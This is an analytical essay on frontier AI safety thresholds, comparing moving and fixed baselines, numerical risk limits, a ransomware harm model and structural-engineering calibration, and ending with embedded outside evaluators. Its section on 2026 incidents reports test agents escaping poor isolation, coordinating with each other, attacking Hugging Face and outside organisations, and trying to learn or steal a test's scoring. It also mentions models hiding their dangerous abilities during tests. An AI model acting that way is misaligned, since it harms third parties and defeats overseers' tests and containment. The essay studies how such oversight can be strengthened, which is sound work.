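Williams and colleagues describe two ways that comparisons with competitors could weaken safety across the industry, even if each company assessed marginal risk perfectly. The first is a sudden "race to the bottom", in which one company abandons a safeguard and others follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. The least responsible company then in effect sets the standard for all.

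OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a competitor that lowers its safeguards was meant to keep companies from undercutting each other, and it would if every company kept such a promise. But the promise only stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company. If a competitor without a similar clause drops most of its safeguards, OpenAI could in principle drop many of its own and still be slightly more protective, as long as it judged that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

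The other route is gradual. Each company accepts a small increase in risk, and nobody adds up the increases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls a similar problem "risk creep".

Suppose each new release may carry up to 10 per cent more risk than its predecessor, and every developer uses the full allowance.

| Release | Risk with a moving baseline | Highest risk with a fixed baseline |
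|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1st | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 8th | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 12th | 3.1 | 1.1 |

If each release may be 10 per cent riskier than the one before and uses the full allowance, the twelfth carries about 3.1 times (1.1¹²) the original risk, even though every release met the rule. The same allowance measured against a fixed baseline would have capped the risk at 1.1 times the original.

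A developer could try to fix this by shrinking the allowance, but to keep the twelfth release within 1.1 times the original risk, each step could add only about 0.8 per cent. No existing evaluation can measure the risk of a catastrophe that precisely. Even a rule that allowed no increase could fail in the same way. If evaluators can't detect a difference of 2 per cent, twelve undetected increases of that size compound to about 27 per cent.

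A moving baseline can also reduce risk. Williams and colleagues cite GAMAB ("globalement au moins aussi bon", or "globally at least as good"), a French principle used in transport regulation. It requires that a new railway system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. When engineers build a safer system, the standard for the next one rises and can't fall back. If each of twelve new systems carried 5 per cent less risk than the one before, the risk would fall to 54 per cent of its original level.

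GAMAB and the competitor clauses both compare new systems with existing ones, but GAMAB doesn't let a railway justify weaker brakes by pointing out that another railway has more crashes. Williams and colleagues make the same point about airlines. They find the closest precedent for the AI companies' reasoning in biological research, where one more laboratory working on a virus that many others already study may add relatively little risk. Those laboratories, unlike AI developers, work under strict regulatory oversight.

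A new train also often replaces an old one, while a new AI model may add to those already in use, so even a well-designed limit on each model doesn't limit their combined risk. If all twelve releases in the example stayed in use and their risks added up, the total would be 23.5 times the original model's risk with a moving baseline and 13.2 times with a fixed one.

Fixed baselines also have problems. Evaluators will find it increasingly hard to say what a team could have done with only the models of 2023. A fixed baseline can also require a company to keep a safeguard that no longer prevents anything, which was the developers' original complaint. If the baseline models were already too dangerous, a new model that stayed within 10 per cent of them would be too dangerous as well.

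In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken collectively over time. A company can make any weakening easier to see by stating the most risk it will accept, in terms of the probability and severity of harm. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from AI and other high-risk industries. On defining the risk they would tolerate, all twelve scored below 25 per cent, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. The scores involve judgement and cover what companies wrote, not what they do.

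## AI thresholds derived from estimated harm

A company can avoid vague words such as "severe" by setting a maximum acceptable probability for a harm of a given size, then working out how capable a model would have to be to exceed that limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such a limit a risk threshold. In the paper's example, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

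A limit on how much risk may rise is still a limit on marginal risk, so it needs a baseline. But it commits the company to a number, and if the baseline is fixed, a competitor's release doesn't change how much risk the company may add.

### From a tolerable harm to a capability threshold

To get from the limit to a capability threshold, analysts need a risk model, which sets out the steps between a capability and the harm and gives an estimate for each. Suppose a regulator will tolerate one large cyberattack per century, on average, that criminals carry out with a particular AI model, where "large" means at least $1 billion in damage. Analysts estimate that 20 groups a year would each try once, and that 1 successful attack in 20 would be large. The chance of success depends on the model's capability, which they measure by the share of tasks it solves on a hacking benchmark. (All the figures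 are invented.)

| Benchmark tasks solved | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Large attacks without safeguards | Attempts that safeguards must block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | one in 500 years | none |
| 40% | 1% | one in 100 years | none |
| 60% | 5% | one in 20 years | 80% |
| 80% | 20% | one in 5 years | 95% |

The estimated risk reaches the limit when the model solves 40 per cent of the tasks, so the capability threshold is 40 per cent. The developer needs safeguards if the model scores above it.

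The last column follows the scheme in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). They call the limit a risk tolerance, the benchmark score a key risk indicator, and the share of blocked attempts a key control indicator. Once a developer fixes any two, the risk model determines the third. If the developer can't build safeguards as strong as the table requires, Campos and colleagues want development to stop until it can.

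They prefer a tolerance that gives numbers for both probability and severity. Where severity is hard to measure, they accept a numerical probability with a description of the harm. Their example is a yearly chance of at most 10 per cent that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

The second column of the table is the hardest to fill in, because nobody has a record of how benchmark scores relate to successful crimes. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts, for instance, which tasks a model would have to solve before it raised a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points.

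### A model of ransomware attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) tried this for nine kinds of cyberattack. SaferAI, which did most of the work, also produced the framework by Campos and colleagues, so the people testing the method are also its advocates.

They give the most detail for ransomware attacks on smaller companies. A group of about ten professional criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a web application. It copies the company's data, encrypts the originals, and demands money to unlock the files and keep the copies private. Without useful help from AI, Murray and colleagues estimate the yearly damage as

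10 groups × 200 attacks each × 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million per success ≈ $102 million

They had little data for their estimate of 200 attacks. One published count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022 would mean about 160,000 attempts by each of the roughly 3,000 people they thought were involved. They suspected that such counts include every phishing email or scan, so they made three estimates of their own: 150 from what a group of ten could manage, 350 from the number of successful attacks per criminal, and 400 from how often a group would need a ransom to stay motivated. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500, and warned that estimates of a group's capacity could easily be wrong by a factor of about 3.

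The two higher estimates are based on an attack success rate of about 10 per cent. At the 6.4 per cent used in the final calculation, they would be about 550 and 625, both above the range.

The 6.4 per cent combines the probabilities of nine steps, all of which have to succeed. For example, the group has a 65 per cent chance of spreading from the first computer to the rest of the network, and a 90 per cent chance of then collecting valuable data. A successful attack costs about $650,000 in recovery and $165,000 in ransom, assuming that 30 per cent of victims pay an average of $550,000.

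As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled the ransom payments up to all 3,000 criminals and got about $600 million a year. An industry estimate for 2024 was $813 million. This is some evidence that the payments are the right order of magnitude, but it can't confirm the separate inputs, since twice as many attacks with half the chance of success would give the same total.

### What the experts expected AI to change

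The next step was to estimate how each input would change if criminals had unrestricted use of an AI model. The researchers tied most inputs to either Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, a benchmark that uses real software vulnerabilities. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. For each combination of input and benchmark task, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They discussed their answers in an online workshop and estimated again.

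Each expert had to make 50 such estimates for a single scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. They also did this for the ransomware scenario to compare the two methods. The results below come from these simulated experts and assume AI with the best benchmark scores available in October 2025.

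| Quantity | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile | 95th ÷ 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 3.7 | 12 | 58 | 16 |
| Attacks per group each year | 71 | 215 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.84 million | 7 |
| Total damage each year | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion | 199 |

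For a model that could solve every task on both benchmarks, the most likely total is $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

The $102 million estimate without AI is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million estimate with AI is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose mean is higher. The similarity of the two figures therefore doesn't mean that AI made no difference.

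The human experts expected AI to increase the damage much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. Some of the human experts' estimates were puzzling. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently having ignored that figure, and another gave the same answer for every task, however difficult.

The simulated experts sometimes predicted that a model able to solve harder tasks would help criminals less. For two of the other scenarios, their estimates implied that the AI of 2025 reduced the expected damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to answers that AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way. The simulated experts also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the mean. The apparent benefit of AI therefore came partly from the assumed tails, which also caused the disagreement between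 the normal and lognormal committees.

### How uncertainty multiplies

Suppose a risk is the product of three inputs, each known only within a factor of 3. The true risk could be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times the central estimate if all three inputs are too low by that factor, or 27 times lower if all three are too high. If the central estimate is one large attack in 100 years, the true rate could be anywhere from one in about 4 years to one in 2,700 years.

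If the errors are independent, they are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If they are also lognormal and each factor of 3 represents a 90 per cent range, the 90 per cent range for the product is a factor of about 6.7 in each direction (3 to the power of √3). But errors often have a common cause. An analyst who overrates criminals' skills will probably overestimate both how many groups attack and how often they succeed, which widens the range towards a factor of 27.

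The ransomware table shows the same effect. If all four inputs reached their extremes together, their combined range would span a factor of about 29,000. Treating the inputs as independent and lognormal reduces this to about 200, which almost exactly matches the range given for total damage. Going from the AI of October 2025 to a model that solves every task only about doubles the most likely damage.

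A regulator who wanted to apply a limit would have to decide which value in the range to compare with it. If the limit for this scenario were $500 million a year, even the model that solves every task would be well within it using the most likely value, but using the 95th percentile, the AI of October 2025 would already have been at three and a half times the limit.

The uncertainty carries over to the capability threshold. In the first table, a fivefold error in the chance of success would move the threshold from 40 per cent of the tasks to either 20 or 60 per cent.

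### Whether numerical limits are feasible

Numerical risk limits made little progress in 2025. Campos and colleagues found no developer that had explicitly set one, and the EU's Code of Practice doesn't contain one. That December, Murray and colleagues described capability thresholds as typical industry practice, and Anthropic was still using them in July 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains the industry's reluctance. The Forum accepts that risk thresholds are the most directly linked to effects on society, but finds them "currently challenging to implement" because developers have no historical data on the worst harms, AI may fail in unprecedented ways, and the interaction between a model and society is hard to predict. It considers capability thresholds a workable compromise because companies can measure capabilities more easily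 than risks. The Forum represents companies that a numerical limit would constrain, but the ransomware model supports its point about the lack of data.

Both sides refer to aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to less than one per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues cite this to show that a regulator can set such a limit for a whole industry. The Frontier Model Forum replies that aviation regulators have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. An OECD.AI article about discussions at the AI Action Summit, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, puts the comparison under the heading "Beware the analogy". By the rule of three, confirming the aviation limit would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. Flight hours can at least be counted, but Murray and colleagues couldn't find a usable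 count of attempted ransomware attacks.

The best argument for estimating harm is that developers accept some risk whether or not they state it. Campos and colleagues point out that a company without an explicit limit still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't tell what it is. An estimate can also show that current practice is unsafe. If five similar models all exceeded the limit, comparing them with one another wouldn't reveal the problem.

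An estimate can also show that a worrying capability is less dangerous than it seems. The Frontier Model Forum notes in a brief on biosafety that helpful information may not be enough to create a biological threat, since a person also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. It therefore wants a threshold based on such information to trigger mainly further assessment or safeguards. A risk model would include obtaining the laboratory and the materials as separate steps.

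Publishing the inputs also makes mistakes easier to find. A reader can see that the estimates of 350 and 400 attacks use a different success rate from the final calculation, and can work out how much this matters. Nobody can similarly correct a company's judgement that a risk is "acceptable".

Critics can answer that the same freedom makes the method easy to abuse. A company could choose 75 attacks per group instead of 200, stay within the published range, and cut the estimated damage by more than 60 per cent. Similar choices for the other inputs would let it reach almost any estimate it wanted. The result would also look more exact than it is. Murray and colleagues print the most likely total damage to a hundredth of a cent, although they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Capability thresholds also leave room for convenient choices, but the result doesn't look like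 a measured risk.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions for now, but not determine them. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those when deciding what to do with a particular model. Campos and colleagues give the risk limit more authority. They think regulators should ideally set it through a democratic process, and that developers should set and document their own until then.

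The two approaches would look similar in daily work, because under both a developer acts on test results. The ransomware model supports the more modest role for risk thresholds. An estimate with a 200-fold range can't show that an AI model is just under a limit, but it could still be good evidence against a practice whose estimated harm exceeded the limit even at the bottom of the range.

### Gross errors in a harm estimate

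The calculation behind a structural code leaves out gross errors. Murray and colleagues don't compare their work with structural codes, but the limitations they list suggest that an estimate of AI risk can leave out such errors too.

Their ransomware model avoids one part of the problem by assuming that criminals have already got around any safeguards, so a developer's mistake in building or running them can't make the estimate too low. Such mistakes can make it too low once analysts give a developer credit for safeguards, as they must to fill in the last column of the first table.

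Take the model in that table that solves 80 per cent of the tasks. If its safeguards block 95 per cent of attempts, the calculated risk is 0.01 large attacks a year, which just meets the limit. Now suppose that a gross error makes the safeguards useless in one year out of 20, perhaps because an employee switches off a filter or a thief copies the weights. The formula for structures with and without gross errors gives

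0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0195

or almost twice the limit. Improving the safeguards so that they block 99 per cent of attempts would reduce the calculated risk by 80 per cent, but the total by only 39 per cent.

Murray and colleagues suggest that later versions could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. That would cover gross errors only if analysts included them in the probability. Analysts would also have to allow for many attackers getting access at once, since they can all use the same published trick or stolen copy of the model.

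A risk model can also leave out a whole route to harm, as the designers of the Dee Bridge left out sideways buckling. Murray and colleagues say their method can't deal with entirely new kinds of attack. They also note that rare catastrophes may account for much of the expected damage, and that experts find them hard to judge. Other omissions make the estimate too high. For example, the model doesn't include new defences that companies might adopt in response to AI. These defences play a role similar to hidden safety in a building.

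Campos and colleagues recommend looking for missing routes through open-ended red teaming, in which testers search a model for dangers nobody listed in advance. They also recommend an audit team independent enough to challenge the company's decisions. Structural codes rely on similar checks against gross errors. A company that skipped the red teaming and the audit could still report the same estimated risk.

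## Whether the engineering case for calibration carries over to frontier AI

Estimates of harm from AI are too uncertain to show that a model is just within a limit, so companies and regulators will probably keep using thresholds based on existing models. Structural engineers also lacked data when they calibrated their targets to existing buildings, and their choice was defensible. AI developers can defend their thresholds in the same way only if the conditions that justified the engineers' choice also hold for AI.

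No published work appears to make this comparison in detail. The nearest is *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong that lists safety targets from many fields alongside the risk of human extinction from AI. The post converts the American bridge target, a β of 3.5 over 75 years, into an annual failure probability of about 3 in a million. It then argues that people who gamble with everyone's lives should accept much less risk than engineers accept for a skyscraper.

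The author takes the codes' numbers at face value, but if Proske's median is right, bridges collapse about 40 times as often as the codes' target. The main point still holds, since an extinction risk of even 1 per cent would be far above both the target and Proske's figure. But the author compares levels of risk and doesn't ask whether a good record can justify a threshold.

Other comparisons are less direct. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* covers nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, but not structures. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* replies to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who wrote in 2021 that AI safety would succeed if the field adopted the best practices of other engineering professions. That debate is about engineering practice in general. The argument below is therefore an inference from two separate literatures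 and has not been tested in either.

Five conditions make calibration defensible for ordinary buildings: they have a long record of acceptable performance, their technology changes slowly, their failures are visible and limited in extent, engineers share a method of calculating β, and separate checks deal with gross errors. Frontier AI doesn't fully meet any of them, but some of the gaps are much easier to close than others.

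### A short record

Suppose frontier models have been in service for a total of 100 model-years and none has caused a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3 per cent per model per year. Lowering that bound to 1 in a million, which is close to CEN's one-year figure for an ordinary building, would take 3 million model-years without a catastrophe. With 100 models in service at a time, that would take 30,000 years.

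Even the 3 per cent figure is optimistic, because it treats the model-years as independent. If the 100 model-years came from 25 models over four years, the models all faced the same attackers and world events, and developers trained many of them in similar ways. Counting calendar years instead, as with the snow in the mountain valley, leaves only four observations. At the same level of confidence, four years without a catastrophe are compatible with a 53 per cent chance each year that some model causes one.

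The count should also include only models that could have caused the catastrophe in question. A chatbot too weak to help anyone make a biological weapon will cause no such attack, however poor its safeguards, so its years in service provide no evidence about those safeguards. If only 5 of the 100 model-years came from models with the relevant ability, the bound would be about 45 per cent a year.

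A record is much more informative about frequent, smaller harms. If reviewers read a random sample of 300,000 conversations and found none in which the chatbot encouraged suicide, the upper bound on the rate would be 1 in 100,000 conversations. A large developer could collect that many conversations quickly. Calibration to past practice could be reasonable for harms of this kind, provided the reviewers can recognise the harm and the old rate was acceptable.

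### Fast technical change

Ellingwood's case for relying on past performance assumed slow technical change. A floor designed to the American loading standard in 1998 was much like one designed in 1982.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, measures change in AI with a "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled human would take. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for the best model in late 2025. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

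The horizon had thus at least tripled in about half a year. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, and it considers results above 16 hours unreliable with the current set. A developer would have trouble showing that a newer model was no more capable than an older one if both scored above the range that the test can measure reliably.

The horizon also depends on the required success rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, it dropped from almost five hours to 27 minutes when METR required the model to succeed 80 per cent of the time. A capability threshold based on what a model "can" do is therefore incomplete without a success rate, just as a failure probability is without a time period.

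A model can also become more dangerous after its release without being changed. Stelling and colleagues point out that users may find new methods of attack or build better tools around it, so that existing safeguards are no longer enough. Bridges have a similar problem when trucks get heavier, but truck weights usually grow over decades. Krywko's Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes AI systems as evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

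Some releases, however, only fix errors in a model or make it cheaper to run, while its abilities stay the same. It is reasonable to judge such an update by comparing it with the old model, for the same reason that an engineer can apply an old target to another ordinary office floor. But a developer may mistake a large step for a small one, as bridge builders did when they thought they were making ordinary extensions of familiar types.

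### Different methods of measurement

Errors in a structural calculation can cancel because engineers share a method, but AI developers have no agreed method for measuring a model's risk.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, summarized eight developers' thresholds as of 2025. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had no public safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta described most of their thresholds in words, and the institute found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's did not clearly map to specific test results. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds refers to models that speed up AI progress well beyond "historical rates", so its definition depends partly on past practice.

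xAI used numbers. Its model was to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. The institute found that neither limit was linked to a particular threat or to particular safeguards.

The figure of 1 in 20 also looks more reassuring than it is. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, a user who kept rephrasing a question would have an even chance of getting an answer within 14 attempts and a 90 per cent chance within 45. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends calling such results an "observed frequency" instead of a probability, and notes that safety benchmarks usually come without confidence intervals. CEN uses the word "notional" for a similar purpose.

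Frontier AI developers also lack a common rule for how much evidence is enough, so they have to decide for themselves. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) contrasts this with cars and aircraft software, where industry standards define how rigorous the safety work has to be for a given level of risk.

A developer that runs the same tests in the same way on its old and new models can still rank them, much as an engineer can rank beams by β without believing the failure probabilities. But a clause that relaxes safeguards because a competitor's model is equally dangerous requires a comparison between companies, whose methods differ, so the errors may not cancel.

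This is probably the easiest of the five gaps to close. Structural engineers agreed on distributions without knowing which were right, and developers could likewise agree on a set of tests, a way of running them and a success rate. The resulting scores would be a matter of convention, but they would be enough to rank similar models.

### Failures that nobody sees in time

When a building collapses, people notice, investigators can examine the wreckage, and the damage is usually limited to that building. Stelling and colleagues write that traditional industries developed their safety practices by learning from such accidents. They doubt that AI developers can do the same, because some harms could be irreversible or global and because a model might hide its dangerous abilities during tests. Every copy of a model also has the same flaws, so the same failure may occur in many places.

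An incident in July 2026 shows how long even a small failure can go unnoticed. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. The agents were being tested for hacking ability at the time.

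At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests went back to April.

The damage was limited in both cases, so the companies could investigate and change their procedures. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil counts investigating incidents and near misses among the basic methods of reliability engineering. AI developers can do the same, so this condition holds to some extent for small failures. It doesn't hold for a catastrophe without a similar, smaller failure before it.

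### Gross errors and the incidents of 2026

In an AI test, the nearest equivalent of a structural gross error is a mistake that leaves a supposedly isolated model with a way out.

The published accounts of the two incidents emphasise different causes. Anadolu Agency describes Anthropic's tests as misconfigured, which points to human error. METR reviewed the OpenAI case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) and concentrated on what the agents did. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked and only secondarily to steal the answers.

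Each incident probably required both a model that strayed from its task and an environment too poorly isolated to keep it from reaching people outside. An investigator would therefore have difficulty naming one primary cause, as with the roof in Bad Reichenhall.

Another important difference from buildings is that an agent trying to complete a task may try many routes until it finds one that somebody forgot to close, whereas snow falls on a roof regardless of which joint is missing its dowels. Suppose 1 test environment in 100 has such a gap (the numbers are invented). A weak model that finds and uses the gap 1 per cent of the time will cause a breach in 1 test out of 10,000. A stronger model that does so half the time will cause a breach in 1 test out of 200, even though the staff make no more mistakes than before.

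Developers who keep their error controls at the level of past practice can become less safe with each more capable model, so they have to strengthen those controls as capability grows. A structural code committee, by contrast, can set the partial factors and leave error controls to someone else, because a stronger beam doesn't make a drawing error more dangerous.

We can't tell from the incidents what share of AI failures comes from human error. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The number is an allegation in a lawsuit, and OpenAI may dispute which incidents count. Suppose there were 80, and investigators explained only four and found a misconfiguration in each. Misconfiguration could then have contributed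 to anything from 5 to 100 per cent of the 80.

The investigators could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the share was about half or more only if the four were a random sample, which they would not be. An attack on a well-known company is more likely to become public than a model opening the wrong file, and disclosures may become more common because companies have started looking. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes a run of reported incidents since late August, which could reflect more failures, more searching or both. As with the surveys of structural failures, even a reliable share would not give a rate, because nobody has published the number of tests that went as planned.

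The separate controls that structural codes rely on were weak in AI companies' written policies. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Some companies may do more than their policies promise. The scores also describe policies from 2025, before the incidents and before several companies agreed to let in outside evaluators.

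### The case for thresholds based on practice

Although the engineering defence mostly fails for AI, one reason to keep thresholds based on practice is that regulators can apply them now. A regulator can check how much computing power a company used to train a model, or whether a new model scores higher than an old one on a stated test, but can't check in the same way whether a model will cause less than $500 million of damage a year when the estimate has a 200-fold range.

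They can also be enforced, at least if companies state them precisely. Stelling and colleagues explain that California's law SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. It remains unclear what counts as a violation, but a court could more easily judge whether a company kept a named safeguard than whether its safeguards were "appropriate".

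Definite promises need protection from later changes, because a threshold offers little protection if a company can delete it after a model has passed it. For example, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework of August 2025 no longer included them. Stelling and colleagues don't establish why xAI removed them.

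Current practice may be most useful as a minimum standard. In 1979, the American engineers took their targets from the middle of the accepted range, but a regulator of AI could take them from the top. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework combining the best provision adopted by any of the twelve companies on each of 65 criteria would score 51 per cent. Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, scored 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company would find it hard to call such a standard impractical, since at least one competitor has already promised each part of it.

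A floor of this kind would raise some standards much more than others. The best governance provisions, such as audits and clear responsibility for decisions, would score 75 per cent, far above the median of 20. The best provisions on risk analysis would score only 28 per cent. Companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, so regulators would have almost no good practice to copy in the area where a new type of failure would be most likely to escape notice.

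### Combining a floor with a ceiling

A regulator could use both current practice and estimated harm by requiring a company to meet the stricter of two standards: a minimum level of safeguards taken from a reference model, and a limit on the harm the company estimates.

In the earlier cyberattack example, criminals using the most capable model without safeguards would carry out 0.2 large attacks a year, and the limit was 0.01. Suppose the reference model's safeguards block 90 per cent of attempts, and the estimate of 0.2 could be wrong by a factor of 5 in either direction.

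| Estimated large attacks a year without safeguards | Attempts to block under the ceiling | Attempts to block under the floor | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 75% | 90% | Floor |
| 0.2 | 95% | 90% | Ceiling |
| 1.0 | 99% | 90% | Ceiling |

The floor protects the public when the estimate is too low, perhaps because the company picked convenient inputs. A company that argued for an estimate of 0.04 would still have to block 90 per cent of attempts. The ceiling protects the public when current practice isn't good enough. In the middle row, a company that only matched the reference model would allow 0.02 large attacks a year, twice the limit.

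If the true value is 0.04, this combination will require the company to maintain stronger safeguards than the limit does, and these may block some legitimate users. The committee that keeps an unnecessarily strong brick wall makes the same kind of mistake, but a regulator may reasonably prefer to err in this direction while the estimates are this poor.

The reference should be fixed, because a moving one allows gradual drift. Fixing a date isn't enough, because developers who improve their tests may discover that the reference model was more capable than anyone had thought. The regulator would then have to retest it, as a code committee has to recalculate β for accepted designs after refining its strength model. Someone therefore has to keep the old model available and working.

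The regulator would also need to state where the comparison stops being valid. A baseline from models that handle tasks lasting a few hours shouldn't automatically apply to models that work for days. Just as bridge committees can limit a target to certain spans and materials, an AI regulator could limit a baseline to a range of capabilities and uses, and require a new analysis for anything beyond it.

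Neither a floor nor a ceiling deals with gross errors. In the earlier example, a mistake that disabled the safeguards in one year out of 20 raised the total from 0.01 to 0.0195 attacks a year. The company could improve the safeguards, have an independent team look for mistakes, or do both.

| Measure | Large attacks a year, including gross errors |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.0195 |
| Independent check that halves the frequency of gross errors | 0.0148 |
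| Safeguards that block 99% instead of 95% | 0.0119 |
| Both | 0.0070 |

Only the two measures together bring the total below 0.01. The figures are invented, and better safeguards could be more complicated and so easier to misconfigure. Still, a regulator who tightened only the capability threshold or only the required safeguards would miss part of the risk.

For tests of dangerous abilities, the independent check would have to cover configuration and containment. Someone who didn't build the test environment would confirm that it was isolated before the test, and someone would watch for activity outside it during the test. CEN recommends that a separate organisation check grandstands and concert halls, and tests of a model's hacking ability seem to deserve checks that are at least as independent.

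### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies began to accept broader outside checks in autumn 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access" to its systems. Both companies also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

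More than 100 researchers and others responded to the first promises with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators who control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company and receive no payment that depends on their findings. They also wanted each company to admit several organisations and let them report where they disagree.

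By late November, the two companies had agreed to quite different terms.

| Company and evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six METR staff have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk teams |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
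| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert controls on them | Six staff work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports |
| OpenAI and METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of whether trained models behave as intended | Staff work on site for six weeks |
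| OpenAI and Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish findings |

METR has the most freedom at Anthropic. METR's staff can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't block publication, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Infobae reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have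 legal powers, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government money should eventually fund it. METR uses its own funding and says it accepts none from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

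OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. The blogger thezvi quotes further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

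Several safety researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. Anthropic had made the same point about standards in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

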